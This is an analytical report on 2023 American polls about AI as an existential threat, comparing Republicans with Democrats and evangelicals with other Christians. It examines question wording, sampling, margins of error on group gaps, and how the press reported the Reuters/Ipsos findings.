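# Partisan and religious differences in American concern about AI as an existential threat in the 2023 polls

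## What did the polls of 2023 set out to measure, and how do they sort people by party and religion?

In 2023, American pollsters asked far more often than before whether artificial intelligence could endanger or end humanity. Many compared Republicans with Democrats, and a few compared evangelical Christians with other people. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May compared Trump voters with Biden voters and evangelicals with other Christians.

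The questions rest on the claim that people may build AI systems more capable than themselves and then lose control of them, with irreversible results. An existential threat from AI means the possibility of human extinction or another permanent, civilisation-wide catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reuses a definition from a 2023 survey of AI researchers: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered that version of the question gave this outcome a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. At least half thought it quite unlikely, but a minority gave estimates high enough to pull the mean to about three times the median.

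Before 2023, the debate over whether AI threatened human existence was mostly among specialists. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Altman (2023) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that public discussion had "advanced dramatically" since ChatGPT's release. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Among their reasons, they cited the risk of "loss of control of our civilization".

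Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. He said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" only after another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, remarked that Altman had not named his worst fear. On 30 May, Altman joined other heads of AI companies and two of the field's best-known scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The statement said that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and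 nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a recent poll as a sign of public worry.

### What the pollsters asked

Pollsters had asked questions of this kind before 2023. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, includes a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which half the respondents agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat. The number of polls grew in 2023. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) counts about 28 good-quality surveys from that year up to September.

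Many of the polls drew on recent news. Within two weeks of the open letter, YouGov asked about a six-month pause. In April Morning Consult (2023) told respondents that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others had called for a pause, and then asked whether existing AI tools could pose an existential threat to humans. Three organisations asked the public about the extinction statement itself in June and July. The Reuters/Ipsos interviews ran from 9 to 15 May, after the letter but before Altman's testimony and the statement, so neither could have influenced the answers.

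The questions also measured different attitudes. YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI might cause human extinction. Public First and Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction within a stated period. Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose between danger and benefit to humanity. Ipsos asked whether they agreed that AI's uncontrollable effects could put the future of humankind at risk. That format is open to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Someone can be very concerned about extinction while putting its chance at 1 percent, or think it fairly likely but feel that other problems come first. A party gap on one question therefore need not appear on another.

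Other polls asked about AI but not about extinction. Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned, and that concern could be about lost jobs or privacy as well as a threat to humanity.

Most respondents had heard little or nothing about AI. When Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,201 adults between 31 July and 6 August, 33 percent had heard or read a lot about it, 56 percent a little and 10 percent nothing at all. The share who had heard or read a lot was up from 26 percent the previous December.

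### Toplines, crosstabs and groups

Pollsters usually publish results in two forms. A topline gives the exact wording of each question and the overall percentages, as in Pew's document from August. A crosstab breaks down the answers to one question by group, such as Republicans, women or people over 65. Some documents combine the two. For the Reuters poll, Ipsos (2023) published a topline with extra columns for Democrats, Republicans and independents, but none for religion or past vote.

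Pollsters commonly sort people by party identification, the party a respondent claims to belong to. Many also count independents who lean toward a party as members of it. Ipsos seems to have done so in May 2023. Only 477 of its 4,415 respondents appear as independents, and the Democratic column includes 397 people who answered a question reserved for Republicans and for independents who might lean either way. A pollster who leaves leaners among the independents gets smaller and more committed party groups from the same population.

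The other way to sort people by party is by recalled vote, the candidate they say they chose in a past election. For the 2023 polls, that meant Trump or Biden in 2020. This method leaves out everyone who did not vote, including those who were too young. It also depends on respondents remembering their vote and reporting it honestly. Independents who voted for Trump or Biden are grouped with that candidate's other voters, as are partisans who voted for the other party's candidate.

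The overlap between party and candidate is large but far from complete. The May poll measured voting intention, not recalled vote, but the two are close enough to illustrate the point. In a contest between Biden and Trump, 77 percent of Republicans chose Trump and 7 percent chose Biden; the rest wanted someone else, would not vote or did not know. Among Democrats, 81 percent chose Biden and 6 percent chose Trump. "Trump voters" and "Republicans" are therefore different groups, so the gap between the two candidates' voters may be wider or narrower than the party gap in the same poll.

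Sorting people by religion is harder than sorting them by party. Pollsters usually rely on one question, whether the respondent is a "born-again or evangelical Christian", and count everyone who says yes as evangelical. They rarely test beliefs or look up which church a person attends. Some pollsters ask everyone in the sample, while others ask only Christians or only Protestants. Asking only Protestants leaves out Catholics who would have said yes. Some analysts report white evangelicals separately, because Black Protestants often describe themselves as born again and mostly vote for Democrats.

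The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* (2023) reports the Reuters/Ipsos figure for "Non-Evangelical Christians" as the comparison group, which excludes Jews, Muslims, atheists and everyone else without a Christian affiliation. The comparison therefore cannot show whether religious Americans in general worry more than other Americans.

### Where the respondents come from

In a probability sample, the pollster selects the respondents, and every member of the population has a known chance of being selected. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards, and each person's chance of being in it is unknown.

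Online polls may or may not use probability samples. In June 2023 Ipsos ran an AI poll on its KnowledgePanel, whose members answer online but come from a probability sample, according to Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023). Random selection does not guarantee that the people who respond are representative. AP-NORC (2023), a partnership of the Associated Press and a research institute in Chicago, reported a cumulative response rate of 3.0 percent for a May 2023 poll. That rate counts as nonrespondents everyone who declined to join the panel, left it or ignored that survey. Pollsters using either kind of sample weight their data, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and race. They then have to assume that the people who answered resemble those who did not.

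A margin of error applies to a probability sample. A margin of 3 points at the usual 95 percent confidence level means that, if a pollster repeated the survey many times, the result would be within 3 points of the true figure in about 95 cases out of 100. Pollsters with opt-in samples often publish a credibility interval instead. It is also written as plus or minus a number of points, but it comes from a Bayesian model, in which the statistician starts from an assumption about the likely answers and updates it with the data. In its note on the method, Ipsos describes a simple version that starts from an assumption favouring no answer over another, takes the widest interval that any result could produce, and enlarges it to allow for weighting.

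The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, warned in *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) that such an interval is only as good as its model, and that there is no easy way to check the model. Ipsos replied in *Our Brave New World*, accepting that online samples suffer from self-selection and describing its own correction for it as a work in progress. AAPOR relaxed its rules in 2015. Pollsters may now report precision for nonprobability samples if they describe the model and its assumptions in detail, though attempts to validate such assumptions are "quite rare" for both probability and nonprobability samples (AAPOR 2016).

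### The error on a gap between two groups

A poll's headline margin of error applies to the whole sample. The margin for any group within the sample is larger, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of people interviewed, so a group a quarter the size of the sample has twice the error. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) gives the example of a poll of 1,000 adults with a margin of 3 points, in which the margin for the 200 Hispanic respondents is 6.9 points.

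The gap between two groups is less certain still, since both figures may be off, and in opposite directions. Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, sets out the formula for two independent samples, and Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, applies the same kind of test to two groups within one survey. With the allowance for weighting it is:

margin on the gap = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] × √deff

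Here p₁ is the share of the first group that gave the answer, written as a proportion (0.60 for 60 percent), and n₁ is the number of people interviewed in that group; p₂ and n₂ are the same for the second group. Each fraction under the root is the variance of one group's share, which measures how much that share would vary from sample to sample. The variance is largest when opinion splits evenly and falls as n grows. The two variances are added because the groups contain different people, so their chance errors are independent. The square root of the sum is the standard error, and 95 percent of chance results fall within 1.96 standard errors on either side.

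The last term, deff, is the design effect. Weighting makes a sample more representative but the results less stable, because a few heavily weighted people can move them. The design effect is usually approximated as 1 plus the square of the ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. If everyone has the same weight, it is 1 and the margin of error doesn't change. In an example from Langer Research, 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5 carry as much information as 667 unweighted ones, and the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.8 points.

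The KnowledgePanel poll of June 2023 had 1,023 respondents, including 256 Republicans and 349 Democrats. Without a design effect, the margin of error for the full sample is about 3.1 points, but the margin for a gap between the parties is much larger. If 60 percent of one party and 50 percent of the other gave some answer, the margin on that ten-point gap would be 8.0 points, or 9.8 with a design effect of 1.5. The gap would be just larger than the margin in the second case. A seven-point gap would be smaller than the margin in both cases, even though it is more than twice the full-sample margin.

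When a pollster publishes a margin of error for each group, a reader can calculate the margin on the gap between two groups by squaring their margins, adding the squares and taking the square root. In May 2023, AP-NORC gave margins of 3.4 points for its whole sample, 5.0 for Democrats and 5.8 for Republicans. The margin on the gap between the parties was therefore about 7.7 points, more than double the margin for the whole sample. The Reuters/Ipsos sample was more than twice as large, so it could detect smaller differences.

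Even a gap larger than its margin of error calls for some caution. Pollsters round toplines to whole percentages, which can shift a gap by up to a point. When no real difference exists, an average of one in twenty comparisons will still exceed the margin by chance. In a very large sample, a gap of two or three points may be real but too small to matter.

The formula also measures only chance error. Pollsters can apply it to an opt-in sample, but the result holds only if weighting has removed the bias in who signed up. Some of that bias may cancel out when the parties are compared. If people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than other people, and equally so in both parties, both parties' figures shift by the same amount and the gap between them does not change. But if the panel misrepresents Republicans in a way that it does not misrepresent Democrats, the gap is wrong,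 and more interviews from the same panel will not correct it.

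## What did the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023 find?

Ipsos surveyed 4,415 American adults online for Reuters between 9 and 15 May 2023. Of these, 61 percent agreed that the effects of AI could put the future of humankind at risk, 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent did not know. Among Republicans, 67 percent agreed, compared with 59 percent of Democrats. Reuters reported that the gap between Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's 2020 voters was slightly wider, and that evangelicals were more likely than other Christians to agree strongly.

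Only five questions in the poll were about AI. Most of the questionnaire dealt with the 2024 presidential election and the federal debt ceiling.

### How Ipsos chose and weighted its respondents

Ipsos used a non-probability sample, drawn from its own online panel, the panels of partner companies and "river" sampling, which recruits people who happen to be using a website or an app. It interviewed only in English and weighted the answers by gender, age, race and ethnicity, region, education and party. It cites the Census Bureau's 2022 American Community Survey for its population targets, but that survey doesn't ask about party, so the party target must have come from somewhere else.

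Ipsos weighted its sample by party but not by religion or past vote, so it did not correct the balance of evangelicals and other Christians, or of Trump and Biden voters. A wrong balance would not by itself distort the percentages within each group. The greater risk is that the evangelicals on Ipsos's panels differ from other evangelicals in ways that weighting by age or education would only partly correct.

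The sample included 2,089 Democrats, 1,642 Republicans and 477 independents. The overall results include the other 207 people, but the party columns do not. Ipsos gave a credibility interval of plus or minus 1.8 points for the whole sample, 2.6 for Democrats, 3.0 for Republicans and 5.5 for independents.

### What the AI questions asked

One of the poll's five AI questions, part of a list of possible worries, asked how concerned respondents were about the increased use of AI. The other four were statements that respondents could strongly or somewhat agree or disagree with, or say they did not know. The statement closest to describing an existential threat was that AI's "uncontrollable effects" could be "so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind".

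People could agree with this statement without being very worried. Because it uses "could" and "may", someone who put the chance of the outcome at one in a thousand could honestly agree. The statement also assumes that the effects are uncontrollable, never mentions extinction, and is open to acquiescence bias. The 61 percent figure measures how many people accept that the outcome is possible.

The table gives the answers to this statement and to three of the other AI questions, in percent. The last column is the party gap, in percentage points.

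| Question | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable effects may risk the future of humankind | Agree | 61 | 59 | 67 | 60 | +8 |
| | Strongly agree | 26 | 25 | 29 | 24 | +4 |
| AI is bad for humanity | Agree | 52 | 49 | 58 | 50 | +9 |
| | Strongly agree | 22 | 19 | 25 | 22 | +6 |
| AI will have unpredictable consequences that people cannot control | Agree | 67 | 67 | 72 | 61 | +5 |
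| | Strongly agree | 30 | 30 | 33 | 27 | +3 |
| Increased use of AI | Concerned | 68 | 69 | 75 | 61 | +6 |
| | Very concerned | 33 | 32 | 37 | 31 | +5 |

The fifth question was whether companies that replace workers with AI should pay a penalty. Democrats agreed with this more often than Republicans did.

Republicans gave the more worried answer to all four questions in the table. The gap was 8 points on the future of humankind, 9 on the vaguer statement that AI is bad for humanity, and 6 on increased use, which has nothing to do with humanity's survival. These gaps are too close together to rank with any confidence, and they give little reason to think that Republicans were worried about existential threats in particular. A more negative view of AI in general would have produced much the same pattern, since it would make people more likely to agree with any negative statement about AI.

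The partisan gap on the future of humankind exists because Democrats were more likely to disagree outright (27 percent, against 19 percent of Republicans). Uncertainty does not explain it, since 14 percent in each party did not know. Among people who gave an opinion, about 78 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of Democrats agreed.

Among independents who gave an opinion, 76 percent agreed, which is closer to the Republican figure than to the Democratic one. The table shows 60 percent of all independents agreeing, similar to Democrats, partly because 22 percent of independents did not know. Another 19 percent disagreed, the same share as among Republicans. With 477 interviews the estimate is rough, but it suggests that Democrats were somewhat more likely than everyone else to reject the statement.

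### The figures that only Reuters reported

In the press release accompanying the topline, Ipsos (2023) summarised the AI answers for the whole sample and mentioned no differences between groups. The comparisons reported in the news come from a Reuters story of 17 May, which Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* reproduces in full. Reuters reported that 70 percent of Trump voters and 60 percent of Biden voters agreed with the statement about humankind, and that 32 percent of evangelicals and 24 percent of non-evangelical Christians strongly agreed.

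Here are those figures beside the matching party figures from the topline:

| Groups compared | Answer | Higher group | Lower group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Biden voters | Agree | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Republicans and Democrats | Agree | 67% | 59% | 8 |
| Evangelicals and other Christians | Strongly agree | 32% | 24% | 8 |
| Republicans and Democrats | Strongly agree | 29% | 25% | 4 |

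The gap is 10 points by recalled vote and 8 by party, but rounding alone could account for much of the difference. Because the published percentages are whole numbers, the 10-point gap could be anything from 9 to 11. The party gap can be narrowed down further because Ipsos also published the shares who agreed strongly and somewhat. Among Republicans, these were 29 and 39 percent, which add up to 68, but the published total is 67, so the exact total must lie between 67.0 and 67.5. Among Democrats, the two shares add up to 58 and the published total is 59, so the exact total must lie between 58.5 and 59.0. The party gap was therefore between 8 and 9 points, and the gap by vote may have been almost the same size.

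If the difference is real, non-voters may help explain it. Trump voters agreed at least as often as Republicans in the sample, and Biden voters at least as often as Democrats. Trump voters also agreed far more often than the sample as a whole. Since the overall figure was 61 percent, people who had voted for neither man must have agreed less often than the two groups of voters combined. Many of them would still count as Republicans or Democrats, which would lower the party figures. They may have been more likely to have no opinion on AI, but Reuters did not report how many in each group of voters disagreed or did not know.

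### Why the political and religious gaps are not comparable

Reuters reported total agreement for voters but only strong agreement for Christians. The 10-point gap between Trump and Biden voters therefore doesn't show that politics divided people more than religion did, even though the gap between Evangelicals and other Christians was 8 points. Only 26 percent of the sample strongly agreed, while 61 percent agreed at all, and the same gap is proportionally larger when the shares are smaller. Evangelicals were a third more likely than other Christians to agree strongly, while Trump voters were a sixth more likely than Biden voters to agree.

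Strong agreement is the only measure with figures for both party and religion. The gap between evangelicals and other Christians was 8 points and the gap between the parties was 4, so religion divided people more on this narrow measure. That might not be true of total agreement. If the additional evangelicals who agreed strongly would otherwise have agreed somewhat, evangelicals could have been more emphatic than other Christians but no more likely to agree overall.

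Reuters did not explain why it changed scales. Reporters often look through several breakdowns and print the one with the clearest contrast. This is reasonable in a news story, but it tends to make differences look larger than they would if the measure had been chosen in advance. The published figures don't show whether that happened here.

### Majorities on both sides

Most Biden voters and most Democrats agreed with the statement about humankind. Those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by more than two to one among Democrats and by about three and a half to one among Republicans. Large majorities of both parties were also concerned about the increased use of AI and expected it to have consequences that people could not control. The statement that AI is bad for humanity was the only one that had majority support in one party but not the other. Most Republicans agreed with it, while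 49 percent of Democrats agreed and 33 percent disagreed.

With a gap of only 10 points, how someone voted in 2020 was a poor guide to what they thought about AI and the future of humankind. In a randomly chosen pair of one Trump voter and one Biden voter, the chance that only the Trump voter agreed is 0.70 × 0.40, or 28 percent, and the chance that only the Biden voter agreed is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percent. In the remaining 54 percent of pairs, both would agree or neither would.

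### The error on the party gap

The gap is modest, but it is larger than chance would easily produce. Ipsos reports a design effect of 1.5. Putting that into the formula for a gap between two groups gives:

margin on the gap = 1.96 × √[ (0.67 × 0.33)/1,642 + (0.59 × 0.41)/2,089 ] × √1.5 ≈ 0.038

The 8-point gap between Republicans and Democrats has a margin of error of 3.8 points, so its range is roughly 4 to 12 points. Squaring the intervals that Ipsos published for the two parties, adding them and taking the square root gives a similar margin of 4.0 points. If Republicans and Democrats held identical views, a gap of this size would occur by chance in far fewer than one poll in a thousand.

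Ipsos' note on method gives a credibility interval of 1.8 points, then adds that the interval "adjusted for design effect" is 3.3 points. But the 1.8 already includes the adjustment. An unweighted sample of 4,415 would have an interval of about 1.5 points. The design effect is 1.5, and multiplying by its square root raises the interval to 1.8. The intervals for the three party groups fit the same calculation. The 3.3 seems to come from adding the design effect to the 1.8, which is not a valid way to combine them. If 3.3 were correct, the design effect would be about 5 and the margin on the party gap would be 6.9 points. The gap would still exceed that margin, though not by much.

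The other results vary in how well they stand up to the same test, with a design effect of 1.5:

| Question | Party gap on the milder measure (agree or concerned) | Margin | Party gap on the stronger measure (strongly agree or very concerned) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of humankind | 8 | 3.8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Bad for humanity | 9 | 3.9 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Consequences beyond control | 5 | 3.6 | 3 | 3.7 |
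| Increased use | 6 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.8 |

All four gaps on the milder measure are larger than their margins of error. The evidence that Republicans were more likely to hold strong views is weaker. The gap in strong agreement about the future of humankind exceeds its margin by so little that rounding could account for the excess, and the gap about consequences beyond control is smaller than its margin.

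Reuters did not report how many Trump voters, Biden voters, evangelicals or other Christians were in the sample, so readers cannot calculate the exact margins of error for its two comparisons. With the same design effect, the 10-point gap between Trump and Biden voters would exceed its margin if each group had more than about 260 people. The 8-point gap between evangelicals and other Christians would need about 360 in each group. A sample of 4,415 American adults would normally include many more people than that from each of the four groups, so both differences are probably too large to be sampling noise.

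These margins cover only chance error, and Ipsos warns that statistical margins of error do not apply to polls of this kind. Part of the gap between Republicans and Democrats could come from how Ipsos recruited them.

Later polls offer a partial check on the overall level of worry. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that 67 percent of 4,446 adults from Ipsos' probability-based KnowledgePanel agreed with the statement about consequences beyond control in August 2025, the same share as in the opt-in sample of 2023. The match is reassuring, but a change in opinion over those two years could have hidden a difference between the samples. The match also does not confirm the party gap of 2023. When Ipsos (2026) repeated the question about increased use of AI on the same panel in June 2026, Democrats were the more concerned party, by 80 to 71 percent.

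### How the press reported the results

Reuters did not print the statement that respondents had read. It wrote that 61 percent believed AI "could threaten civilisation", and elsewhere that they believed it "poses risks to humanity". The poll's statement was more tentative than either, and specified that the danger came from uncontrollable effects. Reuters also wrote that the number of Americans who "foresee adverse outcomes from AI" was triple the number who did not. The ratio is roughly right, at 61 to 22, but agreeing that something could happen is different from foreseeing it. Ipsos had also asked about concern over the increased use of AI, which Reuters reported as concern about AI's "negative effects".

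Other outlets relied largely on the Reuters story, and some mixed up its numbers. TechSpot wrote that "over two-thirds (61%)" of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future, but 61 percent is less than two-thirds. The larger share was the 68 percent who gave a concerned answer to the question about increased use of AI. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reported the two figures separately but described both as about the future of humanity or civilisation.

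The phrase "existential threat", which is not in any of Ipsos' questions, also entered at this stage. Meyer (2023) used it in the Fortune headline *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* and described most Americans as "pretty terrified". The phrase is a defensible label for the statement about humankind, since specialists use it to mean something close to a risk to the future of humankind. "Terrified" has much less support, because only about a quarter of respondents agreed strongly and none of the statements was about fear.

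Business Insider's *Trump supporters and Christians are the most worried* (2023) made the strongest claim about group differences. Part of its headline fits the data, since Trump voters had the highest rate of agreement among the few groups for which Reuters or Ipsos published a figure. But the news coverage did not compare men with women, the young with the old or graduates with non-graduates, and any of these groups might have been more worried than Trump voters. "Supporters" is also less precise than "voters". Someone who voted for Trump in 2020 may have wanted another candidate by May 2023, when about half of Republicans in the same poll named Trump as their choice for the nomination.

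The published figures do not support the claim about Christians. Both sides of the religious comparison were Christian, but a reader of the headline would think that Christians worried more than everyone else. Business Insider's summary line in the same article described the most concerned people as those who "voted for Donald Trump and identify as Evangelicals". That sounds like a single group of evangelical Trump voters, but neither Reuters nor Ipsos published a result for that group.

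The Hill was more careful, leading with the overall figure, that about six in ten saw a threat, and then giving both sides of each comparison. Gizmodo put the 70 percent of Trump voters in its headline and wrote that "just 60%" of Biden voters felt the same way. Meyer called Trump voters "notably" and evangelicals "markedly" more likely to see a threat, although he was comparing total agreement for the voters and strong agreement for the evangelicals. He thought the voting figures would interest anyone trying to predict the political response to AI, and worried that so much alarm might lead to bad laws.

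## Did other polls in 2023 find Republicans more worried than Democrats?

Most other polls did not find Republicans more worried. Three other pollsters, in April, June and July, asked about AI as a threat to human existence and reported the answers by party. In each poll, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was at most 3 points and smaller than its margin of error. By contrast, Ipsos found an 8-point gap in its May poll for Reuters.

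### How many people were worried

In January 2023, before GPT-4 and the open letter, 25 percent of adults were very worried and 30 percent somewhat worried that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", according to the Monmouth University Poll's *Artificial Intelligence Use Prompts Concerns* (2023). The combined 55 percent was up from 44 percent in 2015. People who had followed AI news closely were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing.

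Monmouth University's polling institute paid for the poll itself and has no evident stake in the result. It interviewed a probability sample of 805 adults by telephone between 26 and 30 January, 524 on cell phones and 281 on landlines. Heavy weighting raised the margin of error to 5.7 points, which implies a design effect of about 2.7, so the poll was about as precise as one with 300 unweighted interviews.

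Monmouth's release breaks down the answers on existential threat by age but not by party. The poll could have detected only a very large party gap. The Monmouth University Poll's *State of the Union Weakens* (2023), which reports other questions from the same interviews, gives margins of error of 11.3 points for the 206 Republicans and 10.0 for the 259 Democrats, so the margin on a gap between them is about 15 points. The parties' 34-point difference on a federal AI agency easily exceeds that, but a gap like the one in the Reuters/Ipsos poll would have been too small to detect.

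On 3 April, the commercial polling company YouGov put a blunter question to a much larger sample, asking 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19 percent were very concerned, 27 percent somewhat concerned and 40 percent not very or not at all concerned. YouGov explains that this question came last of three, and AI Impacts notes that respondents had read a message in favour of a pause before answering the question about pausing AI development.

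When YouGov repeated the extinction question on 20 November with 1,989 adults, 43 percent were concerned and 47 percent were not. The 3-point fall in concern is close to what chance could produce, but the share who were not at all concerned rose from 17 to 23 percent, well beyond chance. If anything, more than seven months of news about AI had made the public slightly more dismissive of the risk of extinction.

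### Party, vote and ideology in April

Morning Consult, another commercial firm, surveyed 2,203 adults between 3 and 6 April, about two weeks after the open letter, and published the results under its own name. It asked respondents how concerned they were about each item on a list of things AI might do. One item was that AI would "pose an existential threat to humans", which it did not define. Thirty-five percent were very concerned about this and 28 percent were somewhat concerned.

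Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned. Sixty-six percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned, and 38 percent of each party were very concerned. Concern was also similar among 2020 Trump voters (65 percent) and Biden voters (64 percent). It was lower among people who had not voted in 2020 (58 percent), mostly because more of them had no opinion.

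Unlike Ipsos, Morning Consult did not include people who only lean toward a party in its party groups. This is unlikely to have hidden a gap between Republicans and Democrats, since more committed partisans should differ more in their answers.

People at both ends of the political spectrum were more concerned than those in the middle. Forty-one percent of conservatives and 39 percent of liberals were very concerned, compared with 26 percent of moderates. Moderates were more likely to have no opinion, but even among people who gave one, they were less likely to be very concerned. Independents differed from partisans in much the same way. People with strong political views may be more likely to follow the news or to pick the strongest answer on a scale.

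Conservatives and liberals did differ on another question in the same poll. When asked whether existing AI tools could pose an existential threat, 30 percent of conservatives answered "definitely", compared with 21 percent of liberals. Assuming a design effect of 1.5, which Ipsos reported for its own poll, the margin of error on that 9-point gap is about 5.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

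The two results are compatible. People who answered "definitely" were expressing certainty, and the question was about the tools available in April 2023. A liberal who thought ChatGPT was harmless but its successors might not be could have been very concerned without answering "definitely". Conservatives may have been more certain of the danger without being more concerned about it. The "definitely" figures alone would make Morning Consult's poll seem to confirm the Reuters/Ipsos result, but its figures on concern did not confirm it.

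The parties were about equally concerned overall, but the pattern differed between men and women. Among men, 44 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were very concerned, while among women the figures were 31 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans. Neither gap is clearly larger than its margin of error, but because they run in opposite directions, they differ by 14 points, which is more than the margin of about 12 points for that difference. Morning Consult's table has dozens of rows, however, so this could still be chance, and the pattern would need to appear in another poll before it deserved much weight.

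Morning Consult's respondents did not divide by party on AI in general either. Concern about the current state of AI was 62 percent among Democrats and 60 percent among Republicans, and Democrats were about 3 points more likely to be concerned about AI becoming sentient. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Republicans were 6 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned on a plain question about the increased use of AI, which resembles Morning Consult's question about its current state. The difference between the party gaps on these two similar questions is slightly larger than sampling error would explain.

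Ipsos found a gap between the parties on its plainer question as well as on the one about humanity's future, so differences in how the polls described the existential threat are less likely to explain why their results disagree. The two firms may have recruited different kinds of Republicans, or opinion may have changed in the six weeks between the polls.

### Extinction as a priority and as a probability

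The June evidence is less direct because it concerns what governments should do about the threat. Between 1 and 5 June, YouGov asked 2,000 adult citizens whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) reports that 55 percent agreed, 18 percent disagreed and 27 percent were not sure.

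Democrats and Republicans gave almost identical answers. Fifty-five percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans agreed, and 21 percent of each disagreed. Among people who voted in 2020, 61 percent of Biden voters and 56 percent of Trump voters agreed, a gap in the opposite direction from the one in the Reuters story. That 5-point difference is within its margin of error of 6.0 points, so it could be chance.

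YouGov took its respondents from an opt-in panel but matched them to a random sample from a Census Bureau survey. Unlike Ipsos, it weighted them by 2020 vote as well as by party.

The same respondents did divide by party over AI in general. Forty percent of Republicans thought that AI's overall effect on society was negative, compared with 29 percent of Democrats. That 11-point gap is well outside its margin of error of 6.3 points. The gap between Trump and Biden voters was wider, at 45 to 32 percent. More Republicans than Democrats also supported a six-month pause in some AI development. These results fit AI Impacts' summary of the year's polls, which found that Democrats tended to be more optimistic about AI.

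Republicans' more negative view of AI did not make them more likely to endorse the statement about extinction. The phrase "global priority" may have put off people who distrust international bodies, and the mention of pandemics may have put off people who resented the response to COVID-19. Some people may also dislike AI for its effect on jobs or schools and never think about extinction. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

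Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that studies public attitudes to AI risk, asked how likely extinction was. Its report dates the poll to 14 April in one place and 21 April in another. The respondents came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 2,444 passed the attention checks. The researchers modelled how answers varied with traits such as age, education, party and state, then used the population's known mix of those traits to estimate a national result.

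By that estimate, 9 percent of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent thought so for the next 50 years. In a separate question about daily life, 72 percent worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. The researchers found that this worry varied relatively little between demographic groups. They suggested that YouGov's concern question could mix up how likely people thought extinction was, how bad it would be and how anxious they felt about it.

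Republicans and Democrats did differ when Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. About 6 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats chose AI. But people could choose only one threat, and Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, which left fewer of them to choose anything else. A Democrat and a Republican who thought extinction from AI was equally likely could therefore give different answers, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Republicans were more worried about AI.

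Rethink Priorities commissioned and ran this poll, and wrote that its estimates might inform "policy making and advocacy efforts". AI Impacts cautions that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda and might decide whether to release a survey based on its results. The findings give little sign that the organisation wanted to alarm people, since they include low estimates of daily worry and rank AI last among five named causes of extinction.

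### A poll by an advocacy group

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters online between 18 and 21 July. AIPI is a think tank that campaigns for caution and regulation, so it had an interest in the result, and it used the poll to announce its own launch. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 76 percent of voters believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, including 78 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats.

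Respondents had answered a question about how concerned they were. AI Impacts lists the answers as 24 percent extremely concerned, 19 percent very concerned, 33 percent somewhat concerned and 18 percent not at all concerned. The first three add up to AIPI's 76 percent, but only 43 percent were very or extremely concerned, and anyone with a slight worry had little choice but to answer "somewhat".

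Newspapers again used different verbs. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* described the 76 percent as voters who "thought" AI could eventually pose an existential threat. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* described the Republicans and Democrats as "worried that AI poses an existential threat". The Examiner's wording is closer to the question, but "poses" makes a possible future threat sound like a present one.

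AIPI did not give the number of Republicans and Democrats in its release, but the 3-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero however the sample was divided. Even if all 1,001 voters had been split evenly between the two parties, the margin of error on the gap would have been more than 5 points. With a more realistic 350 in each party, it would be about 6.7 points.

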